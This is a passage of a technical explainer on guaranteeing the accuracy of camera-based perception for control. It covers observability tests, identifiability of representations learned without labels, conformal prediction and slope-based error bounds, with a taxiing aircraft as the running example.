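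Even when the rank shows that the readings determine the state, noise can make the estimate inaccurate. If each position reading may be wrong by 0.5 m, a velocity calculated from two readings one second apart may be wrong by up to 1 m/s. If the readings are ten seconds apart, the error is at most 0.1 m/s, provided the velocity is constant. The smallest singular value of W measures this effect. The closer it is to zero, the more the noise is magnified in some direction.

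*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of the test for nonlinear systems into training. Its perception network compresses an image to a few numbers, and the training objective rewards making the smallest singular value large, so the network learns to keep the information that determines the state. This version is local, meaning it compares a state only with its immediate neighbours. The runway with repeated markings would pass because moving a metre changes the image, even though the place 60 m further on looks the same.

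### Moving to where the sensor is informative

A controller can also choose a route on which its sensors work better. Controllers often plan as if the state were known exactly and leave estimation to a separate program, so they don't take detours to get better readings. VISION-SLS plans the route and the feedback rule together. It computes a tube around the route that contains every state that disturbances and perception errors could lead to, keeps the whole tube within the safety limits, and penalises wide tubes.

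Leeman and colleagues demonstrate this on a standard problem called light-dark. A simulated robot starts near the point (0, 2) and must stop within 0.15 of (0, 0) in both coordinates. A reading taken at horizontal position x may be wrong by up to 0.02(x − 2)², which is 0.08 along the direct route, where x = 0, and zero at x = 2. The planned route bends towards x = 2 before returning to the goal.

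Each method was run 50 times from each of 15 random starting points. VISION-SLS reached the goal safely in all 750 runs. A controller that planned as if its readings were perfect succeeded in 90.13% of runs. Another sought out better readings but left no margin for the remaining error. It succeeded in 87.73%, so seeking better readings was not enough on its own.

The safety proof assumes a bound on the perception error at every state the system may visit. In the light-dark problem, the simulation keeps the error within this bound. With a camera, Leeman and colleagues have to estimate the bound. They compare the network's output with the value expected for the true state, then fit a polynomial in the state that lies above most of the differences. The fitting procedure allows some differences to exceed the polynomial but penalizes them.

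In a simulated car park seen from above, the bound held at 91.4% of 500 random test states after calibration with 50 images, and at 99% with 500 images. The car avoided a region where an obstruction blocked the camera's view. It reached its goal in 98.53% of runs but broke a safety limit in 1.6%. These violations don't contradict the theorem, because the bound fails at some states and the implementation leaves out the error from approximating the car's motion as linear, which the theorem includes. The researchers add that the bound is most reliable near the calibration data and needs recalibration for a new environment.

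### List everything that may vary

A sensor can pass all these checks simply because the sensor model omits an environment factor. In the earlier example, a car's apparent width determines its distance if every car is 1.8 m wide. But if widths vary from 1.6 to 2 m, a 1.6 m car at 80 m and a 2 m car at 100 m both appear 20 pixels wide. An estimator that uses only apparent width must then be wrong by at least 10 m about one of them. The same omission would distort an information bound. Majumdar and colleagues leave inaccurate sensor models to future work.

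The taxiing aircraft's camera mount introduces factors of this kind. Suppose the camera may be turned by up to 1 degree to either side. The image is then practically the same whether the aircraft points 1 degree left with the camera turned 1 degree right, or 1 degree right with the camera turned 1 degree left. Any heading estimate from a single image is therefore wrong by at least 1 degree in one of these cases. Under the steering law, a constant 1-degree error moves the resting position by 0.59 m.

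Motion can resolve this ambiguity. At 5 m/s, an aircraft that points 1 degree away from the runway direction drifts sideways about 9 cm per second. If the images keep indicating a heading error of 1 degree while the crosstrack position stays the same, the camera must be crooked. When the camera angle is added to the state as a third, constant variable, the rank test confirms that motion resolves the ambiguity.

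If a mechanic fits the camera half a metre further out along the wing, the test shows that the readings no longer determine the state. The shift adds half a metre to every position reading, so the columns of W for the position and the shift are identical. However far the plane taxis, the readings can't be used to distinguish the two. Someone has to measure where the camera sits on the wing or add a sensor that the shift doesn't affect.

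## Check whether a representation learned without labels matches the world

Measuring the true state for millions of images is expensive, so engineers often train a network on unlabelled images first. The network learns to summarise each image in a short list of numbers, called a representation or code. An engineer who wants to build a perception module on this representation needs to know whether its numbers correspond to real quantities such as position and light. Identifiability theory gives conditions under which they must correspond.

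### What counts as a match

In this literature, z stands for all the hidden variables behind an image, both state and environment factors. A process g turns them into an observation, o = g(z), and an encoder f turns the observation into a code. The letter h no longer means the sensor but the whole path from hidden variables to code, h(z) = f(g(z)). Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, define identifiability up to a class of transformations: the encoder identifies z if h belongs to that class. Three classes are standard:

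- Order and scale: each code is one hidden variable times a constant.
- Linear: h(z) = Az + b with an invertible matrix A, so each code may mix all the variables. Rotations belong here.
- Elementwise nonlinear: each code is a smooth, invertible function of one hidden variable.

The number of labels an engineer still needs depends on the class of functions h belongs to. If h is linear and there are d hidden variables, the aircraft's position is a weighted sum of the codes plus a constant. Without noise, d + 1 suitably varied labelled images determine the weights and the constant. If h could be any invertible function, no fixed number of labels is enough.

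All of this assumes that the image determines the hidden variables. Where it doesn't, the half-distance limit applies however the network was trained.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Let z₁ be the aircraft's crosstrack position and z₂ the brightness of the light, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose they are independent and Gaussian. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes changes nothing. The variables

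r₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  r₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

are also independent standard Gaussians. A process that first undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same images from r, equally often. The same holds for every other angle, so infinitely many images would not reveal which pair is real.

Mistaking r₁ for the position can cause a large error. If positions have a standard deviation of 3 m (an invented figure), an aircraft on the centreline in light two standard deviations above average has r₁ = 1.41, which would be misread as 4.2 m off the line.

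Like rotations, some nonlinear maps leave the Gaussian distribution unchanged. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses the example of a spiral map, which turns each point about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin. A few labels would be enough to correct a rotation, but not a spiral like this one.

The argument holds for any independent continuous variables, not just Gaussian ones. One can convert them to Gaussians by matching their percentiles, rotate them, and convert back. The result has the original distribution but mixes the variables. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence alone is not enough to identify the variables behind a nonlinear mixture. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved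 that learning to separate the hidden variables without supervision is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. In its experiments, the training objectives did enforce the properties they rewarded, but without labels the researchers could not tell which models had separated the variables well.

These theorems show that no method can guarantee finding the right variables if it uses only the distribution of single unlabelled images and allows any invertible g. A network may still find them by luck, but no one could confirm this from the images alone. The theorems don't apply when the data contain more than single images or when g is restricted. For example, if g is linear, a method can recover independent variables that are not Gaussian.

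### Three kinds of extra information

An *auxiliary variable* is something recorded with each image, such as a class label or the time. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes the usual assumption that the hidden variables are independent once the auxiliary variable is known. Suppose the airport logs the cloud type, and the light has variance 1 under overcast and 4 under broken cloud, while the position has variance 1 under both. Under broken cloud, r₁ and r₂ have a correlation of −0.6, so the assumption rules them out while still allowing the true pair.

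Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general theorem for nonlinear g in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). For d hidden variables, each with a distribution governed by k parameters, the theorem requires dk + 1 conditions across which the parameters vary in sufficiently different ways. Two Gaussian variables with changing means and variances therefore require five conditions. The data then determine the variables up to a linear mixture of them and their squares, and further smoothness conditions remove the mixing. The independence assumption can easily fail on a runway, since glare depends on the heading under every type of cloud.

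*Dynamics over time* can also reveal whether a code mixes the true variables. Suppose each variable follows zᵢ(t+1) = ρᵢ zᵢ(t) + noise, where ρᵢ is the correlation between successive values. The covariance between the next r₁ and the present r₂ is (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/2, while for the true variables it is zero. The order of the images therefore reveals the rotation only if light and position change at different speeds (ρ₁ ≠ ρ₂). For a broader class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise, Klindt and colleagues cite a result that the most predictable feature of a variable is always an increasing or decreasing function of it. Sparse dynamics can reveal mixing too. A steering command directly changes the heading but not the light, so if a code mixes the two, the command changes too many of the code's variables.

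*Interventions* change one variable on purpose. If the code is already linear, h(z) = Az + b, changing only variable i by an amount c moves the code by c times column i of A. Changing each variable once this way gives every column up to scale, and inverting the matrix they form recovers each variable up to scale and a constant. Engineers can make these changes in a simulator. At an airport, they can tow the aircraft sideways, but they can't change only the cloud cover.

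### LeJEPA: recovery up to a rotation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns to give similar codes to related images, such as successive video frames, without reconstructing the pixels. Giving every image the same code would trivially meet this goal, so a version called LeJEPA also pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution.

Klindt and colleagues assume that the d hidden variables are independent standard Gaussians that all change at the same speed:

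z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise. They prove that if the codes are exactly Gaussian, the average squared distance between successive codes is at least 2(1 − ρ)d, and that it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz for a rotation or reflection Q.

The proof splits each code into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃, … of its variance. The correlation between successive values of the code is

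w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

which is largest when w₁ = 1. Any curvature therefore makes successive codes less alike. With ρ = 0.9, a code that is 90% linear and 10% quadratic has a correlation of 0.891 instead of 0.9.

A second theorem bounds the error when training is imperfect. If the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance of the codes differs from the ideal by ε, then for some rotation Q the mean squared error is at most D + (ε + D)², with D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). The slightly curved code above has δ = 0.018 and D = 0.1, so its error is at most 0.11. For positions with a standard deviation of 3 m, this is a typical error of 1 m. With ρ = 0.99, as in video with a high frame rate, the same excess loss gives D = 0.91 and an almost useless bound. The theorem bounds only the average error, not the error on any single image. Computing δ also requires the hidden variables' ρ, which nobody knows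 for real video.

Klindt and colleagues prove that, within their class of worlds, only Gaussian hidden variables guarantee a linear code. They concede that observations alone cannot show whether real hidden variables are Gaussian. They argue that quantities that matter for a task often combine many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian, but they call this an argument rather than evidence.

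Another assumption is that each variable's next value depends only on its own present value. This fails for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, because its next crosstrack position also depends on its heading.

The experiments confirm the theorem where its assumptions hold. On artificial data with up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear readout of the codes explained over 99.9% of the variance. In a more realistic test, the encoder received rendered pictures of a two-jointed robot arm. The readout explained 95% of the variance when the researchers drew the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process, but never more than about 50% when a controller moved the same arm towards goals, with the same rendering. Recordings of a well-steered aircraft resemble the controller case, since steering keeps the aircraft near the centreline.

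Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind natural photographs, so Klindt and colleagues could test only a consequence of the theory on them. They trained simple classifiers on the codes to recognise nine annotated properties of the images. The classifiers averaged 67.7% accuracy with LeJEPA and 58.9% with DINO, another label-free method trained on the same images. Better accuracy shows that the codes contain useful information, but they could contain it without being linear in the hidden variables.

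Real scenes also have more hidden variables than any encoder has outputs. In a test with eight variables, an encoder with fewer outputs kept some of them well and the rest poorly. Researchers don't yet know which variables an encoder will keep, so position might be among those it loses.

A last theorem shows that planning with the codes gives the same plan as planning with the true variables, provided that the costs do not change under rotation. A requirement to stay within 3 m of the centreline does not meet this condition, because it restricts only one variable.

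### DSReg: recovery of individual variables

To remove the remaining rotation, *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) uses each variable's footprint, which is the set of observed values it affects. Suppose z₁ affects the observed values o₁ and o₂, while z₂ affects o₃ and o₄, for a total of four effects. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects all four values, for a total of eight. The method chooses the rotation with the fewest effects.

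The theorem assumes that the code is already a rotation of the true variables, that no two footprints are identical, and that effects do not cancel each other by coincidence. Then the rotation with the fewest effects recovers every variable, though possibly in a different order or with the sign flipped. One footprint may lie inside another, which earlier theorems of this kind did not allow. The method can therefore separate light that affects every pixel from a sign in the scene that affects only a few. But it can't separate the sun's brightness from the camera's exposure time if both change every pixel.

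In practice, the program estimates the effects by linear regression among images with similar codes. It then minimises the sum of the absolute effects, because a count is hard to optimise. The researchers acknowledge that minimising the sum can in principle give a different rotation from minimising the count.

Recovery was nearly perfect in simulations with distinct footprints, even nested ones. When two footprints were identical, the program failed to separate the pair, as the theory predicts. For encoders trained on rendered pictures, the program did as well as a rotation fitted with labels. All the benchmarks were simulated or rendered, and the method has not been tested on a physical robot.

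### Recovering only what the task needs

A perception contract for taxiing involves position and heading but not the colour of the hangars. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate the variables that matter for a task from the rest, without assuming a particular distribution or using interventions.

The first result is a proven test for whether two stretches of a recording belong to the same task. If two actions contribute to one outcome, they become statistically dependent once the outcome is known. For example, if an aircraft reached its gate after two turns and the first was too wide, the second probably compensated. The test checks whether states from the two stretches are dependent given the task and the neighbouring states. Including the neighbouring states rules out dependence that arises only because one state leads to the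 next. The test assumes that images determine the hidden states and that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than a coincidence. The tasks must be known, inferred or included in a list of candidates.

According to a second result, penalising the number of variables linked to a task separates the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones at each moment. An engineer still needs labels to find out how the relevant variables encode position in metres.

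### Does good performance imply a correct model?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind reason in the opposite direction, from an agent's performance to what it must have learned. They consider an agent, such as a classifier, that makes a decision from partial observations. They assume that it performs well under a large set of known changes to the environment, including random mixtures of changes. They prove that, except in finely tuned environments, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model is exact if the decisions are optimal.

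The proof uses the point at which the decision flips. Suppose one change makes option A better by an unknown amount a, and another makes option B better by b. If the first change occurs with probability q and the second occurs otherwise, the options are equally good when qa = (1 − q)b. If the decision flips at q = 0.25, then a is three times b. Many such comparisons recover the whole model. The theorem excludes decisions that affect the environment, so it applies to a single estimate but not to an aircraft that steers by its estimates.

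Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act over many steps. Let P be the probability that an action in state s leads to state s′. The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals: to repeat the action n times and reach s′ at most k times, or to reach it more than k times. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so the value of k at which its choice switches reveals P. If the agent's success rate on every goal with up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, the error in the recovered probability is at most

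√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, this is 0.09. No such result holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because even an optimal agent of this kind provably need not encode anything about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, accurate models could be recovered from trained agents even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

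The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes the state directly and chooses its actions without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, though its bound for randomised agents requires δ below one half.

The premise is a more serious problem for a safety argument, because an engineer who could show that a perception module performs well under every shift would already have the guarantee and would not need the theorem. The bound is also weak for rare events. If P = 0.001 and n = 101, the permitted error is 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than P itself, so a competent agent may have learned nothing about a brake failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

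The theorems also prove less than the word "model" suggests. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for predictors of motion, video generators and simulators, and that some think any policy contains one. Richens and colleagues use the term for a table of transition probabilities that an outsider can compute from the agent's choices. They do not claim that the agent uses this table to plan.

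### High scores for the wrong representation

Researchers usually check identifiability on artificial data, where they know the true hidden variables. They often compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) by pairing each code with a different hidden variable and averaging the correlations. A score near 1 should mean that each code matches one variable.

Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC can approach 1 for codes that mix the hidden variables when those variables are correlated. For example, the same 30-degree rotation of two variables gives an MCC of 0.87 if they are independent, 0.94 if their correlation is 0.9, and 0.99 if it is 0.99. Position and heading are correlated on a steered aircraft, so MCC could realistically be misleading there.

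MCC also doesn't penalize missing variables, so an encoder that returns one of ten variables perfectly and drops the other nine scores 1. With few samples, random codes with no connection to the data can score well too. They reached 0.83 when there were twice as many samples as codes. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random encoder alongside the real one and using far more samples than codes.

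Another score, R², measures the share of variance in the true variables that a readout of the codes explains. It was robust to correlation and to random codes in these tests, but a linear mixture and a perfect separation both score 1. A third score, DCI-D, measures whether each code helps to predict only one variable. It rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the researchers added more mixed codes. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, had already found that such scores do not always agree.

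Even a high R² can leave a sizeable error. For a position with a standard deviation of 3 m, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of about 0.7 m. Computing any of these scores also requires images with known true values, so checking a representation learned without labels still requires labelled data.

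## Bound the error from labelled samples

An engineer can measure the error on a labelled image by comparing the network's estimate with the true state. With enough such images, the engineer can use statistics to bound the error on unlabelled images, as long as both sets come from the same source. The proofs don't require a model of the camera or knowledge of how the network works.

### Counting failures

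Suppose a network's position error exceeds 0.5 m on a fraction p of all images. A test on n independently drawn images then finds no such failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% when p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After n trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 images without a failure, the limit is 0.0003. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures.

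A similar calculation works when the test includes failures. The hypothetical network that failed on 100 of 10,000 images has a failure rate of at most 1.2%, with the same confidence.

Small failure rates take many trials to establish this way. A rate of one in a billion, roughly the limit for catastrophic failures in aviation, would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

### From ranks to an error bound

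Conformal prediction takes a tolerable failure rate α and computes an error bound r that the network exceeds at a rate of at most α, whereas counting takes a tolerable error and bounds how often the network exceeds it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction.

The engineer sets aside n labelled images that played no part in training, computes the error on each and sorts the errors by size. The next image will have an unknown error. Under exchangeability, every order of the n + 1 errors is equally likely, so the new error can have any rank from 1 to n + 1 with equal probability. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest held-out error is therefore k/(n + 1), or more if there are ties. The engineer picks the smallest k for which this is at least 1 − α:

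k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 999 held-out errors and α = 0.01, k is 990, so the bound is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m (an invented figure), the next estimate will be within 0.8 m of the truth with at least 99% probability.

The bound is finite only if k ≤ n, which requires n to be at least 1/α − 1. For α = 0.01, that means at least 99 images. With exactly 99, the bound is the largest of their errors, and with fewer it is infinite.

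The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it holds for a bad network too, though the bound will be large. It does require images that weren't used in training. A network usually has smaller errors on its training images than on new ones, so the training errors would not be exchangeable with the error on the next image.

The engineer can also rank something other than the plain error, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of what to rank the most important one in applying the method. For the taxiing aircraft, perception errors affect the steering only through the sum of the position error and 0.59 times the heading error. Ranking the absolute value of this sum gives a single bound in metres and doesn't penalise the network when position and heading errors cancel.

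### What the 99% refers to

The 99% is an average over everything random in the procedure, including the choice of the 999 calibration images. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) points out that an engineer who relied on it for many predictions would need a new calibration set for each one. In practice the engineer has one set, which may happen to contain too few difficult images.

For independent samples from one distribution, the coverage that a particular calibration set provides follows a known distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if no two errors are equal and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, it is

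Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)).

With 999 calibration samples (n = 999) and a target error rate of 1% (α = 0.01), coverage averages 99% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. About one calibration set in twenty gives less than 98.4% coverage. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) credits Vladimir Vovk with the first guarantee for a fixed calibration set, in 2012.

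An engineer can protect against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher rank. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a binomial formula to choose it. For at least 99% coverage with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the formula gives the 995th smallest of 999 errors instead of the 990th. A finite bound of this kind requires at least 299 images, because (0.99)ⁿ must be at most 0.05. With 299 images, the bound is the largest observed error. This agrees with the 3/n rule, which puts the rate of larger errors below about 3/299, or 1%.

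A cruder formula can require far more samples than necessary. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) adds √(ln(1/β)/(2n)) to the required coverage, where n is the number of samples and 1 − β is the confidence. For 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the total stays below 100% only when n reaches almost 15,000, so smaller sets give no finite bound.

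Exchangeability alone does not ensure this second guarantee. Suppose someone shuffles 1,000 images, uses the first 999 for calibration and tests on the last. The order is exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds. But the calibration set determines which image is left, so coverage given that set is either 0% or 100%.

The engineer must also use separate images for training and calibration. A variant called full conformal prediction uses the same samples for both. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some ways of scoring the errors, its coverage is zero for almost a fraction α of all datasets.

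### Average coverage can fail at dusk

Neither guarantee has to hold for a particular kind of scene. Suppose 5 of the 999 calibration images show the runway at dusk, with errors around 6 m, and all the others have errors below 0.8 m (the numbers are invented). The bound is the 990th smallest error, so it is below 0.8 m. It holds for 99% of images but fails for every image taken at dusk.

Ideally, the coverage would be at least 99% for each particular image. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. If images vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must return bounds of infinite expected width for almost every image. This is because the calibration data practically never include the exact image that comes next. Errors could therefore be small on all the calibration images and huge on a tiny set of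 others that includes the new one, and a method that guarantees coverage for every distribution must allow for that possibility.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, then tried a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of cases. Keeping the overall failure rate to at most αδ is enough, because even if all the failures fall in one such group, the failure rate there is at most α. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, this means 99.5% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. To guarantee 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of runway images, an engineer would need 99.99% coverage overall. That takes at least 9,999 calibration images, with the largest error among them as the bound.

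The theorem covers all conceivable groups, including absurd ones. If engineers list the groups in advance, they can calibrate each one separately, giving each its own guarantee. Each group needs at least 99 images for α = 0.01. If only one image in 200 shows dusk, a random collection would need about 20,000 images to include 99 of dusk. Taking pictures at dusk is easier, and the guarantee still holds because the dusk images have to be exchangeable only with future dusk images.

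A group that nobody listed, such as wet runways at dusk, remains unprotected. Further assumptions about the data can help. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions a method by Zhang and Candès that achieves approximate coverage for individual cases by assuming the errors follow a mixture distribution.

The program must also be able to determine which group an image belongs to. It can use a clock to check whether it is dusk, but it can't choose a bound based on how close the aircraft is to the runway's edge, because it doesn't have the aircraft's true position.

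### Count runs, not images

Images from one run are not independent, so they don't count as separate trials. Suppose the 10,000 clean images came from 100 runs of 100 images each. If only the runs are independent, there were 100 trials, and the 3/n rule bounds the fraction of runs with a failure at 3%. It doesn't support an error bound of 0.0003 per image.

A safety proof for a whole run also needs the error bound to hold at every step. One way to ensure this is to use the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the failure probabilities at each step. For 100 steps and α = 0.05, each step may fail with probability 0.0005. Calibrating each step separately, using the errors from all the runs at that step, takes at least 1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999 runs. The union bound is loose here because large errors tend to occur together in a few bad runs, and the sum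 counts them as if they were spread over many.

Another way is to score each run by its largest error at any step and apply conformal prediction to the scores. The dependence within a run then no longer matters, and 19 runs are enough for a finite bound at α = 0.05. But one difficult place determines the bound for the whole run. Boeing's network was unreliable only where a second runway crosses the first, yet the errors there would set the bound for all 2,000 m.

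Matthew Cleaveland and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting the error at each step before taking the maximum, so the bound can be wide at some times and narrow at others. They choose the weights using a separate set of runs.

The sampling unit has to match the claim. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), the unit is a whole environment, because the robot must work in places it has never visited. By the same logic, 2,000 runs at one airport count as one sample if the claim concerns new airports.

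Cherenson and Panagou treat each multi-robot mission as one sample, and their score can allow for some robots failing. If a mission succeeds when four of five robots keep their errors within limits, its score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' errors. They also point out that using the bound can invalidate it, because when engineers widen a safety margin to match the bound, the robots take different paths and their errors change. The method therefore also has to bound how much the change in margin can increase the scores, which is one of several repairs for cases where exchangeability fails.

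### Different bounds for different regions

Errors often depend more on where a vehicle is than on how long it has been moving. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into regions and computes an error bound for each. The bounds are for reachability analysis, which follows sets of true states and can look up the right bound for each, so the vehicle doesn't need to know which region it is in.

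A run's score in a region is its largest error there. Each region i gets a share αᵢ of the permitted failure probability, and conformal prediction turns the region's scores into an error bound ηᵢ. By the union bound, the errors stay within these bounds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the sum of the shares. Summing over regions instead of steps gives far fewer terms. With α = 0.05 split evenly over 7 regions, each region needs at least 139 runs that pass through it. A separate bound for each of 90 steps would need 1,799 runs.

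A genetic algorithm chooses the region boundaries and the shares by recombining and randomly changing candidate solutions to improve them. It searches for small bounds, especially in regions the vehicle visits often or early, because early errors have more time to grow. Geng and colleagues use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to compute the bounds, which keeps the guarantee valid.

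With probability at least 1 − α, the real run then stays inside all the sets that reachability analysis computes from these bounds.

The regions make this computation slower. When a set of states crosses a boundary between regions, the program must follow each part separately, with its own bound. These branches multiply from step to step, although many overlap. Geng and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of branches. If there are more, the program groups those whose centres are close together and replaces each group with one set that encloses it. The result is still sound because the enclosing set contains every state from the group, but it also contains states that the vehicle can't reach.

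The first test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must swing back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image. The network had trained on sharp images, but the researchers blurred the images in all 4,000 runs. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test whether the bounds held in the target 95% of runs.

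With 7 regions, the widths of the computed sets over all 90 steps added up to 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best result of Cleaveland's time-based method. The bounds held in 95.2% of the test runs for the region-based method and 94.2% for the time-based one. But the region-based analysis took 256 hours to compute, compared with 48 for the time-based one. With only 2 regions, the total width was more than 9, which is worse than the time-based result.

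Some of the region-based bounds held in only 94.7% of test runs. This is consistent with the theorem, because its 95% guarantee is an average over calibration sets and 2,000 test runs leave a random error of about half a percentage point.

Conformal prediction allows the calibration images to differ from the training images, so the bounds remained valid for a network that had never trained on blurred images. They would no longer be valid if the images became more blurred after calibration, because the calibration images have to match those the network sees in use.

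The second test simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner in a corridor over 50 steps, or five seconds. The perception module estimates the car's heading and distance from a planned path using 21 lidar readings. The region-based method had only a small advantage here. With 9 regions, its computed sets covered 2.456 m² in total, compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based result. It proved that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, while the largest clearance the time-based method proved was 19.99 cm.

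The limit on branches mattered more. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the proven distance to the wall from 9 cm to 20.95 cm, and the computing time from 49 hours to 109. Raising it to 500 took 336 hours of computing and didn't increase the distance further.

Both results allow one run in twenty to leave the computed sets. They apply only to runs with the same controller and the same distribution of starting positions as the runs in the data.

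### Dense samples and a limit on the slope

A bound for every state, rather than for most runs, requires an assumption about what happens between the samples. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, assume that the error changes only gradually. If it changes by at most S for each unit of distance from a sample, then

error at s ≤ error at the sample + S × distance to the sample.

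As an invented example, suppose the error at a sampled position is 0.2 m and S is 0.2. The error at a position 1 m away is then at most 0.4 m. The samples only have to be close enough together. They don't have to be random, and the bound doesn't involve probability.

The difficulty is to find S. Dean and colleagues take N further samples around each original one, spaced so that every point is within ε of a sample, and measure the steepest slope Ŝ. The true slope could be steeper between samples, so they add a margin:

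S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ.

Here τ is a distance from the original sample beyond which the steepest slope occurs, and L limits how fast the error can change between any two neighbouring points. With Ŝ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 m, τ = 0.5 m and L = 0.9, S is at most 0.2. But L is assumed, and no finite number of samples can confirm it. The edge of a shadow could make the error jump within a few centimetres, and the measured slopes won't show a jump that falls between two samples.

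In a control loop, the bound also depends on itself. The error is small only near the samples, and the vehicle stays near the samples only if the error is small. Dean and colleagues resolve this for vehicles with known linear dynamics. Let D₀ be how far the vehicle would stray from the samples with perfect perception, and let Φ be how far one metre of error can push it. With R₀ as the largest error at the samples, the distance D from the samples and the error E satisfy

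D ≤ D₀ + ΦE,  E ≤ R₀ + SD.

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

E ≤ (R₀ + SD₀) / (1 − SΦ),

provided that SΦ is below 1 and D stays within the radius where the slope limit holds. (The paper prints the numerator without the factor S, but the steps of its proof lead to the formula above.) With R₀ = 0.2 m, D₀ = 0.5 m, S = 0.2 and Φ = 1, the error is at most 0.375 m and the vehicle stays within 0.875 m of the samples. If S were 0.8, the limit on the distance would be 3.5 m. With a slope limit that holds only within 2 m of the samples, the proof would fail.

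Engineers can reduce Φ by designing a controller that reacts less strongly to perception errors, but the vehicle then follows its path less closely. Dean and colleagues show that the condition SΦ < 1 cannot be relaxed for a certain class of systems. If the controller violates it, there is an error function with slope S that makes the system unstable.

They tested the approach on synthetic images of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. One perception program for CARLA matched each image to about 200 reference images with known positions. Another was a neural network that needed about 30,000 training images. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away until perception failed.

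The number of samples is the main obstacle to using this method outdoors. A grid of spacing ε within a radius r takes about (r/ε)ᵈ samples, where d is the number of dimensions. Dean and colleagues can let d be the number of state variables because they assume the state alone determines the image. At an airport, light and weather also affect the image, which increases d.

Suppose a contract tolerates an error of 0.5 m, and the error at the samples is at most 0.3 m. This leaves 0.2 m for the change between samples. Scale every factor to run from 0 to 1, and suppose the error changes by at most 4 m times the largest change in any factor. Every possible case must then be within 0.05 of a sample in each factor, which takes 10 values per factor. The grid grows as follows (the numbers are again invented):

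| Factors in the grid | Images needed |
|---|---|
| Crosstrack position and heading | 100 |
| + distance along the runway | 1,000 |
| + time of day | 10,000 |
| + cloud cover | 100,000 |
| + rain | 1,000,000 |
| + wear of the paint | 10,000,000 |

At one picture a second, the last grid would take 116 days to photograph, even if the engineers could control the weather. Halving the margin from 0.2 m to 0.1 m doubles the number of values each factor needs to 20, so seven factors need 128 times as many images. Conformal prediction gives a finite 99% bound from 99 images however many factors there are, but only because it doesn't limit where the failures occur.

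## Prove that small changes to the input cannot change the output much

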